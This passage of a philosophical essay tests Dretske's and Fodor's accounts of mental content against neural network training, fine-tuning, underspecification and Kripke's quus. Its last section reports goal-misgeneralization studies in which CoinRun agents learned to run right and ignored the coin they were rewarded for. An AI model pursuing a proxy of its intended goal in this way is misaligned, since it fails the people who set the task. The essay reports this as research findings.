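A weighted history does better, though the result depends on the weights. Suppose people had used the name 10,000 times for the mainland before Polo, and then used it 100 times a year for the island. If every use counts equally, uses for the island take a century to match those for the mainland, by which time generations of sailors would have been using the name to find the island. If uses count according to how much they shape what people now do with the name, it comes to refer to the island much sooner. Evans's own solution was similar. He held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate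 with it.

Looking only at recent uses also gives the right result for the atlas. But suppose Polo had written to himself about the island every day for ten years, and nobody else had used the name in that time. With a ten-year window, his mistake would have become true through repetition alone, which is hard to believe.

The comparison between names and brain states is imperfect, because a name belongs to a community whose members can correct one another and a brain state doesn't. But it still shows that a historical theory must allow a mistake to become a new meaning. A weighted history seems to do this best, because one mistake changes very little and many can change a lot. It could also allow, as the first reply does, some vagueness in how large a share a new cause needs before the meaning changes.

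### Candidates for the end of pretraining

A network's training has a definite end, when its weights are frozen, but a particular state may finish acquiring its content at a different time. Engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can compare them to see when a network's features formed.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 checkpoints from two language models in the Pythia family, each trained for 143,000 steps. Most features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and tended to last. Simple features that respond to the preceding piece of text appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If each feature has its own learning period,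 a single network has many learning periods, which begin at very different times.

This study couldn't show a lasting feature changing what it responds to. It used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes all the checkpoints at once. A crosscoder gives each feature one pattern of activity over the inputs, and only the feature's strength and direction can differ between checkpoints. If a dog feature gradually began responding to foxes too, the crosscoder might show this as an old feature fading while a new one grew.

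In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used the same kind of tool on three language models with about a billion weights each, to find which features helped them make verbs agree with their subjects. In one model, early checkpoints relied on detectors for fragments of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones relied more on features for whole classes of words, such as prepositions. Some of these features appeared after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so steady accuracy did not mean that learning had ended.

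Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used a different method that comes closer to following one feature through a change. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, and treated features from neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on a sample of text had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model were stable across most of the checkpoints. By step 1,000, 73 per cent of them had appeared in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one, and they already responded to much the same text as they would at the end of training. Their effects on the model's predictions took much longer to settle. When the researchers restored these features' early directions in the finished smaller model, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features.

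On Dretske's 1981 account, these features had most of their content after 1 per cent of training. On his 1988 account, a state acquires its content along with its function, and these features' functions were still changing. The features' stability is less surprising given that the researchers selected them for having lasted, and counted a feature as lasting only if its activity stayed similar.

The matching rule also imposes its own distinction between a change of meaning and a replacement. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages, 100 of them about dogs, and a feature is simply on or off. At one checkpoint it is on for the dog passages. At the next it is on for those and for 20 passages about foxes. The correlation is 0.90, so the rule counts this as one feature that has broadened. If there were 210 fox passages instead, the correlation would be just under 0.50, and the rule would count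 the dog feature as gone and the broader one as new. This is a reasonable way to keep records, but it can't establish whether a state has changed its meaning.

Features in image models also become more specific. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed a small image classifier through 300 passes over its training pictures. After one pass, 70 of the 825 features they examined (8 per cent) responded mainly to a single class of object. After 300 passes, 461 of 1,406 (33 per cent) did. These counts are for the whole network, so they don't show that any particular feature narrowed from "furry animal" to "dog", but they fit Dretske's suggestion that learning refines concepts.

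A model's internal representations can keep changing through the end of training, even where its predictions have stopped improving. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for", through training on about 2 trillion pieces of text. For the 16 elements where grammar fixes what comes next, the model's loss at those points had stopped falling after 4 per cent of training. But the set of units that responded most strongly to each element was still changing at the last checkpoint, and only 14 per cent of the units in the set at the 4 per cent mark remained in the final one. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the element from the model's activations almost perfectly at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam tried it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*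 (2026) reports similar reorganisation in two other language models.

Dretske assumed that the same structure is in the child's head during the lessons and when she sees the airplane. In Wilam's model, whether this holds depends on what counts as the representation. If it is a particular set of units, it never stops forming. If it is whatever pattern the rest of the network can read, it may have formed early and then moved from one set of units to another. The second description seems better, because the later parts of the network depend on the information and not on which units carry it. But a theorist has to choose one before asking when the representation finished forming.

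### Fine-tuning, updates and prompts

Language models usually go through several stages of training, starting with pretraining on a large body of text. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a program strengthens whatever in the model produced the high-scoring ones. Each stage has its own data and its own standard of success, so a theorist who appeals to the learning period has to say which stages belong to it.

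Later stages of training seem to adjust a model's features more than replace them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one autoencoder to compare 13 checkpoints of a small model during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found that only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew stronger were mostly for layout and arithmetic symbols, while those for the things and units in the problems grew weaker. The paper also tested 29 problems that a related model had begun to solve after this training, and found that the earlier version could solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, a 2026 paper on predicting the effects of fine-tuning, likewise found that fine-tuning on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features.

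Other measurements make fine-tuning look more disruptive. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a small Google model on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the raw activity before and after training had a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the direction is unchanged. When Chopra converted the activity into features, the similarity was only 0.557. Part of the gap may come from the conversion. A feature of this kind is off below a threshold, so if the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 switches it off. A small change in the network can then look like a large change in what it represents.

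A feature's meaning can also change while its average activity stays the same. Suppose its activity falls from 3 to 2 on a passage about a dog and rises from 0 to 1 on one about a fox. The average is 1.5 before and after, so the measure that Du and colleagues used to rank features would show no change. *From Weights to Features* (2026) instead averages the size of the change on each input, which gives 1 here. To find out whether a feature's meaning has changed, researchers need to know which inputs gained or lost their effect on it.

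Developers can also keep training a model after they release it. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, because test reports and safety reviews all refer to one exact set of stored numbers. The paper proposes a way for a model's weights to keep changing while the released file stays the same. An unchanged file would then no longer show that learning had ended.

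In mid-2026, no single method was best for continual learning, in which a model keeps adapting as its tasks or the facts change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods. Those that revise the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best but was sensitive to noise in the rewards. Like the radiologist, a model that learns this way has no final day of training to mark the end of its learning period.

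A model with frozen weights can still pick up new uses of words from its prompt. A user might write that "dog" includes foxes in a certain catalogue, give three examples, and get the answer "dog" for a fourth fox. The prompt has probably changed which states lead to the word "dog" without changing what the model's dog state means, since a capable model can still answer no if the user then asks whether foxes are really dogs. A conversation that introduces a made-up word is a better candidate for a short learning period, because it may produce new content. If the user calls foxes with white-tipped tails "blicks", the model may form a temporary pattern of activity whose role depends entirely on the examples in the prompt. A theory that requires lasting changes to the weights would not count even this as learning.

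### A feature that spreads from dogs to foxes

Suppose a feature forms during pretraining, and 900 photographs of dogs contribute equally to its role in the network. The pretraining data contain no foxes. The engineers test the network on 100 foxes, and the feature fires at 5 of them. A farmer then asks for an alarm that warns of foxes near the henhouse. The engineers fine-tune the network on 500 photographs of foxes, each of which contributes as much to the feature's role as each dog photograph did. The feature now fires at 95 of the 100 test foxes and sets off the alarm. The engineers freeze the weights and install the network on the farm.

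If the learning period ended with pretraining, the feature still means "dog", and every firing at a fox is false. The alarm would then work because of errors that the engineers deliberately trained into it. If the learning period ran until the engineers froze the weights, the feature means "dog or fox" on the farm. But then the 5 early firings were either true because of training that hadn't happened yet or had no content when they occurred, and neither option is attractive.

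If the boundary is vague, the 5 early firings were false and the firings on the farm are true. The change happened somewhere among the 500 photographs, and there is no fact about which one completed it. This is only possible if fine-tuning counts as a second learning period that can overrule the first, which Dretske's 1981 account doesn't provide for.

A weighted history gives a date once we choose a threshold. If a kind of animal belongs to the content only when it supplies at least 20 per cent of the contributions, foxes qualify at the 225th fox photograph, because 225 is 20 per cent of the 1,125 contributions up to that point. If the threshold is half, foxes never qualify, since all 500 fox photographs make up only 36 per cent of the total.

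Suppose, on the recent-selection view, that only the latest 300 contributions count and the threshold is again 20 per cent. Foxes now qualify at the 60th photograph. But dogs drop out of the latest 300 as foxes are added, and after the 241st fox they make up less than 20 per cent. From then on the feature means just "fox", and firing at a dog is a mistake, even though nothing in fine-tuning discouraged it. Someone could reply that a feature keeps a content until learning acts against it, but then meanings would widen easily and narrow only when something corrected them.

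The weighted view fits this case best, although its threshold would have to be vague to be believable. On this view, the 5 early firings remain false, the working alarm doesn't depend on errors, and the feature doesn't stop meaning "dog" merely because no dogs have appeared lately. These conclusions assume that fine-tuning made the feature itself fire at foxes in general. Fine-tuning might instead have built a separate fox feature and connected that to the alarm. The engineers could check by testing the original feature again. If it still fired at only 5 of the 100 foxes, there would be no reason for its meaning to change, and those 5 firings would be as false after fine-tuning as before.

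## Whether inputs never met in learning still count

In his main objection, Fodor grants Dretske a learning period that ends on a known date and contains no mistakes. In the case of the frozen dog network, he could grant that the training photographs included no foxes and that the unit fired only at dogs. By Fodor's argument, a later fox still wouldn't cause a misrepresentation, because a fox shown during training would also have made the unit fire.

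### A fox that arrives too late

Fodor stated the argument with letters. R is a type of state, S is the kind of situation that causes it during learning, and T is a different kind of situation that causes it later. With the dog state as R, dogs as S and foxes as T, it goes like this:

1. During the learning period, dogs cause the dog state and nothing else does.
2. Learning ends. Later a fox causes the dog state, and Dretske counts this as a misrepresentation.
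3. A fox would also have caused the dog state if one had turned up during the learning period.
4. What a state stands for depends on what it is correlated with, and this includes what would have caused it as well as what did.
5. Learning therefore linked the state to dogs or foxes, and not to dogs alone.
6. So the state means "dog or fox", and it is true when the fox causes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who finishes her training with dogs and sees a fox immediately afterwards. If the fox had appeared just before she finished, it would have triggered the same state. It is hard to believe that the fox causes an error only because it appeared a minute later.

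Dretske could deny that everything that triggers the state now would have triggered it then. Suppose someone develops cataracts at seventy and starts mistaking foxes for dogs in daylight. When she learned what dogs were, at three, a fox in daylight wouldn't have fooled her, so the argument gives no reason to include it in her concept. But this reply only works for errors that come from a change in the learner. Fodor stipulated that T would have triggered the state during training, and many ordinary errors meet that condition. In a frozen network, practically all of them do. The weights on the farm are the ones that training ended with, so a photograph that makes the unit fire now would also have made it fire when training ended.

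Cummins raised the same difficulty in the chapter after *Covariance II*, starting from Dretske's requirement that a state indicate something with a probability of 1. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates it with mice and shrews. Suppose a child learns from mice alone, and a month later a shrew sets off the same state. Cummins asked how the state could ever have been a perfect indicator of mice if it can occur when only a shrew is there. According to the lecture notes, the state meant "mouse or shrew" all along, because its content depends on what would set it off, not on which animals the child met. Cummins concluded that the tokening caused by the shrew doesn't carry the information that a mouse is there, so it can't have the content "mouse" if content is a kind of information.

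Dretske had a partial answer to Cummins, since he held that a tokening gets its content from its type, as a patch of blue ink does on a map. But that works only if the type indicated mice during learning, and the shrew case puts this in doubt. Dretske could also insist that real learning always produces a perfect indicator, so a child whom shrews can fool hasn't finished learning. Cummins replied that there may then be no real learning, because animals seem to learn to recognise things without ever becoming perfect at it.

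### Why Dretske can't just ignore the fox

The obvious reply to Fodor is that no fox was present during learning. Likewise, the young bird ate monarchs but no viceroys, so a theory based on what happened during learning can apparently exclude viceroys from what the bird's representation means.

Dretske can't easily say this, because his notion of information depends on what could have happened as well as what did, as his thermometer example shows. He applied the same standard to people. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door doesn't know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny. Johnny rarely comes home so early and is elsewhere today, but as long as he is a relevant possibility, the sight of Jimmy doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy.

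Dretske also used untaught examples to rule out overly broad concepts. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample in a child's lessons about water also carries information about oxygen. He argued that her concept is still a concept of water, and that we can show this by testing her with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. She won't call rust "water", and this test counts even if her lessons included no rust. But if her response to rust can show that she doesn't mean "something with oxygen in it", her response to white vinegar should be able to show that she means "water or vinegar".

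Fodor reports that Dretske accepted this consequence in at least one case. The case adapts one from Putnam (1973), who imagined XYZ, a liquid that people can't tell from water at normal temperatures but that has a different chemical formula. Putnam put XYZ on another planet, Twin Earth, where it takes the place of water. In the case Fodor describes, one planet has both liquids, and someone there learns the concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. According to Fodor, Dretske held that when she believes something is water, she believes that it is H<sub>2</sub>O or XYZ. None of her samples were H<sub>2</sub>O, so it belongs to her concept only because it would have had the same effect on her.

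In *The epistemology of belief*, Dretske (1983) defended a principle that fits this verdict. He held that if a system can't process the information that something is Q, it can't represent anything as Q. The learner can't tell the two liquids apart, so she can't pick up the information that something is XYZ and not H<sub>2</sub>O.

The principle is less of a problem for the dog state. Foxes in daylight never trigger it, so in good light the animal can pick up the information that something is a dog. Dretske also wrote that people take special care in a learning situation to make the signal strong enough to deliver the information. A defender could therefore say that no careful teacher would have held a lesson at dusk, and that a fox in good light wouldn't have triggered the state. This is a fair answer for errors caused by poor conditions, but it makes the learning period matter only because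 conditions were good then. Cummins interpreted the theory that way anyway. On his reading, a state means what it would indicate in ideal conditions, and Dretske had added the implausible claim that lessons provide them. The answer also doesn't help with viceroys, which look like monarchs even in good light.

Dretske could instead drop the causes that learners never met. The bird's state would then mean "monarch", and the person who learned from XYZ would mean XYZ. But if an animal learned from 95 dogs and only those dogs count, its state means "one of those 95 dogs", and it will be mistaken about the next puppy it sees. To include the puppy, the theorist has to look beyond the actual encounters. If the puppy counts because it would have set the state off, the fox counts for the same reason. If the puppy counts because it is the same kind of thing as the 95, the theorist has to explain why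 that kind is "dog" and not a wider kind that includes foxes.

A better way to exclude the fox is Dretske's idea of irrelevant alternatives, possibilities that we may treat as having a probability of zero. Foxes might be irrelevant for an animal that grows up on an island without any. (In the case of the two liquids, both exist on the learner's planet.) But then the content depends on why the learner never met a fox. Suppose that a fox crosses a certain park on one day in 50, and that an animal learns about dogs there over ten days. The chance that no fox appears is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent. If none appears, foxes were still a real possibility throughout, so the animal's state means "dog or fox". An animal on the island could have the same brain and the same list of encounters, yet its state would mean "dog". Only the islander could mistake a fox for a dog, and only after leaving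 home or after someone brought foxes to the island. Some errors are like this, including the bird's error about viceroys in the next valley, but most everyday errors aren't, because people mostly confuse things that have been around them all along.

### What the teacher would have said

Fodor considered another reply on Dretske's behalf. If one of the foxes that the learner never met had set off the state during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected the learner, but she wouldn't have done so if one of the unmet dogs had set it off. On this view, the state means "dog" because the teacher would have disapproved of a response to anything else.

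Fodor thought Dretske could not accept this, because it abandons Dretske's basic principle that a state's correlation with the world fixes its content. Two learners' states could respond to exactly the same things and still differ in content because their teachers wanted different things. Fodor could not accept it either, because it relies on the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs. That intention has a content of its own, so the theory would explain the learner's content by assuming the teacher's.

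The change of principle matters only to someone who wants to keep the 1981 theory. The circularity is more serious, but a defender might try to avoid it by describing the teacher without mentioning her intentions. She is disposed to say "no" on some occasions and not on others, and an observer could record these dispositions without knowing what she intends.

But the teacher's dispositions include her mistakes. If the fox at dusk would have fooled her too, she would have said "yes", and the learner's state would mean "dog or fox at dusk". We can call that "yes" a mistake only because she intended to reward responses to dogs. If we leave her intentions out, we face the disjunction problem again, this time about the teacher.

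Broomhilda, the girl in the example, practised on shrews because her tribe needed a mouse. Her teachers knew that the animals were shrews and rewarded her for catching them, so what they rewarded differed from what they intended to teach, even though they made no mistakes. If what they would have rewarded fixes the content, her state means something like "mouse or shrew". It means "mouse" only if we consider what the lessons were for.

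### Correction by the environment

An environment can correct a learner without anyone intending it. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* describes a creature called Buster, who learns to flee from furms, imaginary animals that sting. A murm sets off the same state in Buster but doesn't sting. Suppose Buster learned from furms alone. If he had met a murm before the lesson was complete, he wouldn't have been stung, so the encounter wouldn't have strengthened the link between his state and running away, and might have weakened it. Another furm would have strengthened it. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's aims, so it serves the same purpose as a teacher's corrections without the circularity.

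According to the lecture notes, it is still doubtful that this helps Dretske, because the state never strictly indicated furms, just as the bird's state never strictly indicated monarchs in the mixed valley. A theorist could reply by relying on correction by the environment alone, but then the state would mean something like "stinging thing that looks like that". A young furm that had not yet grown its sting would have had the same effect on Buster as a murm, and a stinging insect of the same shape would have had the same effect as a furm.

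A similar dispute exists about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a hypothetical example of rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, so that dogs are less likely to notice them. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argued that such a state means "dog" and not "something that looks like a dog", since only real dogs eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar replied that, to explain the rabbits' success, the state should mean something like "predator with such and such characteristics". Foxes eat rabbits too, so a rabbit that froze at a fox at dusk would have benefited. Correction by the environment would therefore exclude a stuffed dog from the content but not the fox.

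Correcting what a creature does is also different from showing that one of its states is false. The lecture notes draw this distinction when they discuss another complaint about the 1981 account, that it rules out errors during learning, when we would expect them to be most common. A possible reply is that a beginner's blunders are errors of behaviour, in which the creature does something that isn't good for it, and needn't involve a false state. Anyone who accepts that reply must also apply it to Buster. The missing sting would have shown that running from a murm was wasted effort, but not that Buster had represented the murm as a furm.

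### What the target would have been

The training program corrects a neural network mechanically, but it needs a target to do so. A claim about how training would have corrected the network's response to a fox therefore depends on what the target for the fox would have been, and there may be no fact about that.

In the park, people supplied the targets. Suppose five annotators had seen a photograph of a fox at dusk, three had taken it for a dog, and the engineers had used the majority's label. The target would have been "dog", and training would have strengthened the unit's response to the fox. The target also depends on the form the annotators filled in. If it had offered only "dog" and "cat", even annotators who recognised the fox might have ticked "dog" as the closer of the two. A third box for "neither" might have led to a different target. If there is a fact about the target, it depends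 on what the annotators would have thought and on what the engineers wanted from them. This is the teacher reply again, and Fodor's objection applies in full.

A simulator's reward depends on intentions less directly. Suppose engineers train the gate controller on a simulated farm where the dogs are large and the cats are small. A line of code therefore gives a reward of +1 for opening the gate to an animal that weighs more than 8 kilograms and −1 for opening it to a lighter one. No foxes appear in the simulation, but the code would have returned −1 for a 6-kilogram fox and +1 for a 9-kilogram fox. This is a definite fact about the reward, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would have thought of the fox. The engineers' intentions explain why the code exists, but the code returns the same numbers whether or not they match those intentions.

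The code gives the naturalist a definite standard, but not the one the engineers intended. By the code's standard, the controller is right to open the gate for the heavy fox and wrong to open it for a 5-kilogram terrier. We can call this a mistake in the code only by appealing to what the engineers meant. Code can also fail to cover some cases. If this code had instead looked up each animal's species in a list containing only "dog" and "cat", it would have given no reward for a fox until someone decided what the reward should be and added an entry.

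In next-word prediction, anyone can look up the target if the text exists and was only left out of the training data. Suppose instead that a user types a new description of an animal with a narrow muzzle and a bushy, white-tipped tail, ending with "It was a". Nobody has written the next word. Perhaps 80 out of 100 people would have continued with "fox", 15 with "dog", and 5 with something else, such as "trap". Over many such continuations, a model would have the lowest loss if it gave these words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. There may be a fact about what people would tend to write without there being a fact about what the next word would have been.

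Writers also differ from teachers, because few of them were trying to correct a model, and most wrote before any existed. Training uses only the string of letters, which we can describe without mentioning meaning. But writers choose words for what they mean, so a claim about what they would have written depends on what they would have thought. A theorist could avoid relying on writers' thoughts by counting only texts that exist, but then the many inputs that nobody has written down would have no target.

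Correction depends least on anyone's intentions when a network is trained to predict its next camera image. If a fox had walked past during training, the next image would have supplied the target, and no one would have had to decide what to call the animal. But the loss would have penalised only a wrong prediction of the image. If foxes at dusk look and move like dogs for the next second, a network that treated the fox as a dog would still have predicted the right image, so training would not have corrected it.

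### One corrective update

Suppose the target for the fox would have been "not a dog", setting aside who would have decided this. Does the correction show what the network represented without it? A very small classifier with two inputs is enough to test this. The muzzle input is 2 for a long muzzle and −2 for a short one, and the tail input is 3 for a bushy tail and 0 for an ordinary one. The classifier adds up the weighted inputs and uses a standard formula to turn the total into a probability that the animal is a dog. Totals of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

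The training animals were long-muzzled dogs and short-muzzled cats, all with ordinary tails. At the end of training, the muzzle weight is 1. The tail weight started at 0 and stayed there because the tail input was always 0. A fox has a long muzzle and a bushy tail, so its total is 1 × 2 + 0 × 3, or 2. The classifier gives it a 0.88 probability of being a dog, the same as it would give a dog.

The program makes one update with the target "not a dog", which is a probability of 0, so the error is 0.88. For the logarithmic loss, the program lowers each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.25, the muzzle weight falls by 0.25 × 0.88 × 2, or 0.44, to 0.56. The tail weight falls by 0.25 × 0.88 × 3, or 0.66, to −0.66. The fox's total is now 0.56 × 2 − 0.66 × 3, or −0.86, which gives a probability of 0.30. If the target had been "dog", the error would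 have been −0.12 and both weights would have risen slightly.

| Probability of "dog" | No update | After one update with the target "not a dog" | After one update with the target "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Fox | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Both updates start from the same weights, and nothing in those weights favours either one, so the results differ only because the targets differ. If the correction a network would have received fixed its content, two networks with identical weights and training could differ in content because the people available to label a fox would have labelled it differently, even though neither network was ever shown one.

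Fodor's objection concerns the network that received no update, which outputs 0.88 when shown a fox with its weights held fixed. The teacher reply concerns a network that would have existed if the fox had appeared in training with the right label. That network separates foxes from dogs by using tails, which the original doesn't use. The update therefore shows what a different network would have done. It also shows that the inputs contain enough information to separate the two animals, so a network of this design could learn to represent dogs as distinct from foxes. On Dretske's principle about what a system can process, the original network couldn't yet represent that difference, because its tail weight was 0.

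A correction can sometimes reveal what a person meant before it. If a woman calls a fox a dog, hears that it is a fox, looks again and agrees, this is some evidence that she had meant "dog" and had been wrong. Her agreement counts as evidence because she could have refused, as she would if someone told her that her own spaniel was a cat. The program adjusts the classifier whether or not the correction is right. If an annotator had labelled an ordinary dog "not a dog", the program would have moved the muzzle weight from 1 to 0.56, just as it did for the fox.

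If the original network was wrong about the fox, some standard must already have applied to it when the fox walked past. According to selection accounts, that standard comes from the training that actually took place, where a high output for dogs lowered the loss. But in this classifier's training, a high output for long muzzles lowered the loss by exactly as much, because only the dogs had them.

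## Which of several coinciding properties was learned

The small classifier's training didn't distinguish dogs from long muzzles, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't have changed that. When several properties always occur together in training, a network can do well by responding to any of them. Only inputs that have one property without the others can show which one it responds to.

### Two functions with the same loss

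If the same classifier's tail weight starts at −1 instead of 0, training still raises the muzzle weight to 1 and never changes the tail weight. It still gives every training dog a 0.88 probability of being a dog and every cat 0.12, so its loss is still about 0.13 on each animal. But a fox's total is now 1 × 2 − 1 × 3, or −1, so its probability of being a dog is 0.27 instead of 0.88.

The same thing can happen with any loss that scores outputs one example at a time. A function's expected loss is its average loss over the training distribution:

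L(f) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Here x is an input, y is its target, P(x, y) is the probability of drawing that pair, and ℓ is the loss on one example. An input outside the support has probability 0, so the function's output there adds nothing to the sum. Two functions that give the same outputs on the support therefore have the same expected loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

The inputs that would separate two functions are often rare rather than impossible. If one photograph in a million shows a fox, foxes are in the support of the distribution and the two functions' expected losses differ slightly. But a sample of 10,000 photographs has a 99 per cent chance of containing no fox, and on such a sample the two functions have the same loss.

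Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) measure it as the share of a model design's possible weight settings that do well on training and held-out data but disagree about inputs from outside that distribution. In one of their examples, a network can correctly label photographs of birds in natural surroundings by using either the birds' shapes or the backgrounds. They also trained several models to answer questions about pictures, forcing each to use different visual clues, and the models agreed on most of the training and held-out questions.

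The problem also arises when nobody intends it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models in fields from medical imaging to language processing could perform equally well on held-out data yet behave very differently in use. According to Teney and colleagues, changing only the random numbers used in training produced such differences.

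### Plus and quus

Kripke's function quus shows the same problem in arithmetic. For two numbers below 57, x quus y is x + y; otherwise it is 5. If a speaker has never added a number as large as 57, all her past answers fit both addition and quus. She now works out 68 + 57 and says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the answer she should give, rather than 5. Smith forgets to carry, but the sceptic's question arises even for a speaker who has never made a mistake.

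Engineers could give a network exactly this history by training it on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 until it gives every sum correctly. Addition and quus would fit that training equally well. But the network's weights would still dispose it to give a particular output for 68 and 57, which might be 125, 5 or 119.

The engineers can find out what the network will do by running it, but it is harder to tell whether it has made a mistake. They would score 119 as an error because they had addition in mind. To call that answer a misrepresentation, a theorist needs something in the network or its history that favours addition over every other function that gives the same 3,249 answers.

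### Flies, prey and specks

In Buckner's example from animal learning, a state that controls a bird's pecking may indicate "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" all at once, to differing degrees. Rewards strengthen the state according to how well a stimulus predicts food, and all four properties predict food to some extent.

In a made-up case, the bird pecks at 80 houseflies, 10 other flies, 5 other edible insects and 5 bits of drifting ash, and it gets a reward for everything except the ash.

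| Possible content | Pecks that fit it | Rewarded pecks that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 80 | 80 |
| Fly | 90 | 90 |
| Prey | 95 | 95 |
| Small, dark, moving speck | 100 | 95 |

"Speck" fits the most pecks, but "prey" fits all the rewarded ones and no others. On Rupert's reading of recruitment, the state therefore means "prey" and the 5 pecks at ash were mistakes. The rewards would not favour any of the four properties in a valley where the only small, dark, moving things were houseflies, because all four would fit every peck and every reward.

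### Water, oxygen and white spirit

In the child's lessons about water, two properties coincide by law, since all water contains oxygen. Dretske thought that her concept depends on which features of the samples cause her response, so he used her response to rust to rule out oxygen. He illustrated this kind of cause with the example of a friend who announces himself by three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The pattern of the knocks, not their pitch, makes you believe that your friend has arrived.

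Untrained samples are a good way to find out what causes a response, but as the white vinegar showed, using them to fix content can make the content include lookalikes. White spirit, a clear paint thinner, contains no oxygen, so if the child calls it "water", her answer is even more direct evidence against "oxygen" than her answer to rust. But it is equally direct evidence against "water", and suggests that she means "clear liquid".

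To avoid this, Dretske would have to treat her "no" to rust as evidence of what she means and her "yes" to white spirit as a mistake. Someone could do the reverse and say she means "something with oxygen in it" and was wrong about the rust. That reading is far-fetched, but her answers alone don't rule it out.

A better reason to treat the two answers differently is that she would probably take back her "yes" if she smelled the white spirit, whereas no amount of looking or sniffing would make her call rust "water". This lets some of her answers count as mistakes, much as Jackman's appeal to more firmly entrenched dispositions does. It doesn't let a "yes" count as a mistake when none of her senses can tell the liquid from water.

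### How close the correlation must be

Buckner develops a dilemma for Dretske from a 1992 paper by Godfrey-Smith, who pointed out that Dretske used "indication" in two senses. The strict sense requires a probability of 1, as Dretske insisted in 1981, while the looser sense requires only a weaker correlation.

Under the strict requirement, the bird's state indicates only "speck", because it also fired at ash. This content is definite, but it makes the pecks at ash correct. Buckner objects that animals almost always make mistakes while they learn. They stop improving when greater accuracy isn't worth the effort, and other creatures deceive them. A theory with this requirement allows errors only after the animal has left the environment it learned in.

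If a correlation of 0.9 is enough, the bird can make mistakes while learning, but "fly", "prey" and "speck" all qualify as contents. Raising the threshold to 0.95 rules out only "fly". No threshold rules out "speck", because every peck that fits a narrower content also fits "speck". Buckner concludes that Dretske can't both give the state a definite content and allow realistic mistakes.

Strict correlation doesn't always determine which property was learned. In the small classifier's training, being a dog and having a long muzzle both correlated perfectly with a high output. Dretske's 1981 rule was to choose the piece of information nested in no other. But some dogs, such as pugs, have short muzzles, and foxes have long ones, so neither property is nested in the other and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

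The looser requirement does better when rewards help to fix content. The 5 bits of ash then separate "prey" from "speck", which no threshold could do. A few unusual cases during learning can therefore do more to settle the content than many ordinary ones.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used a simple video game called CoinRun to test the effect of a few unusual cases. A program, called an agent, starts at the left of each level and makes its way past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives the only reward, which is 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

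The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers estimated how often this agent would have hit an invisible coin. It got the visible coin only slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, found that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and suggested that the trained agent might simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

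The results improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits 55 per cent of the randomly placed ones, it misses about 9 of the 20 in every 1,000 levels and loses about 0.9 per cent of the possible reward. Running right then earns slightly less than going for the coin, whereas before the two earned the same.

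The training levels don't have to cover every position used in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, and then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, the agents kept relying on its usual location until the area was quite large.

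The researchers also tested which property the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. When they let it pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. This suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The agent also had a separate network, called a critic, that estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two networks had come to depend on different properties, although they had learned from the same levels.

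The agent's low rewards on the altered levels count as errors under the scoring, but running past a coin isn't a false representation. The experiment doesn't show that the part of the agent that chose its movements had any state representing coins. Moving the coins revealed a disposition the agent already had when training ended.

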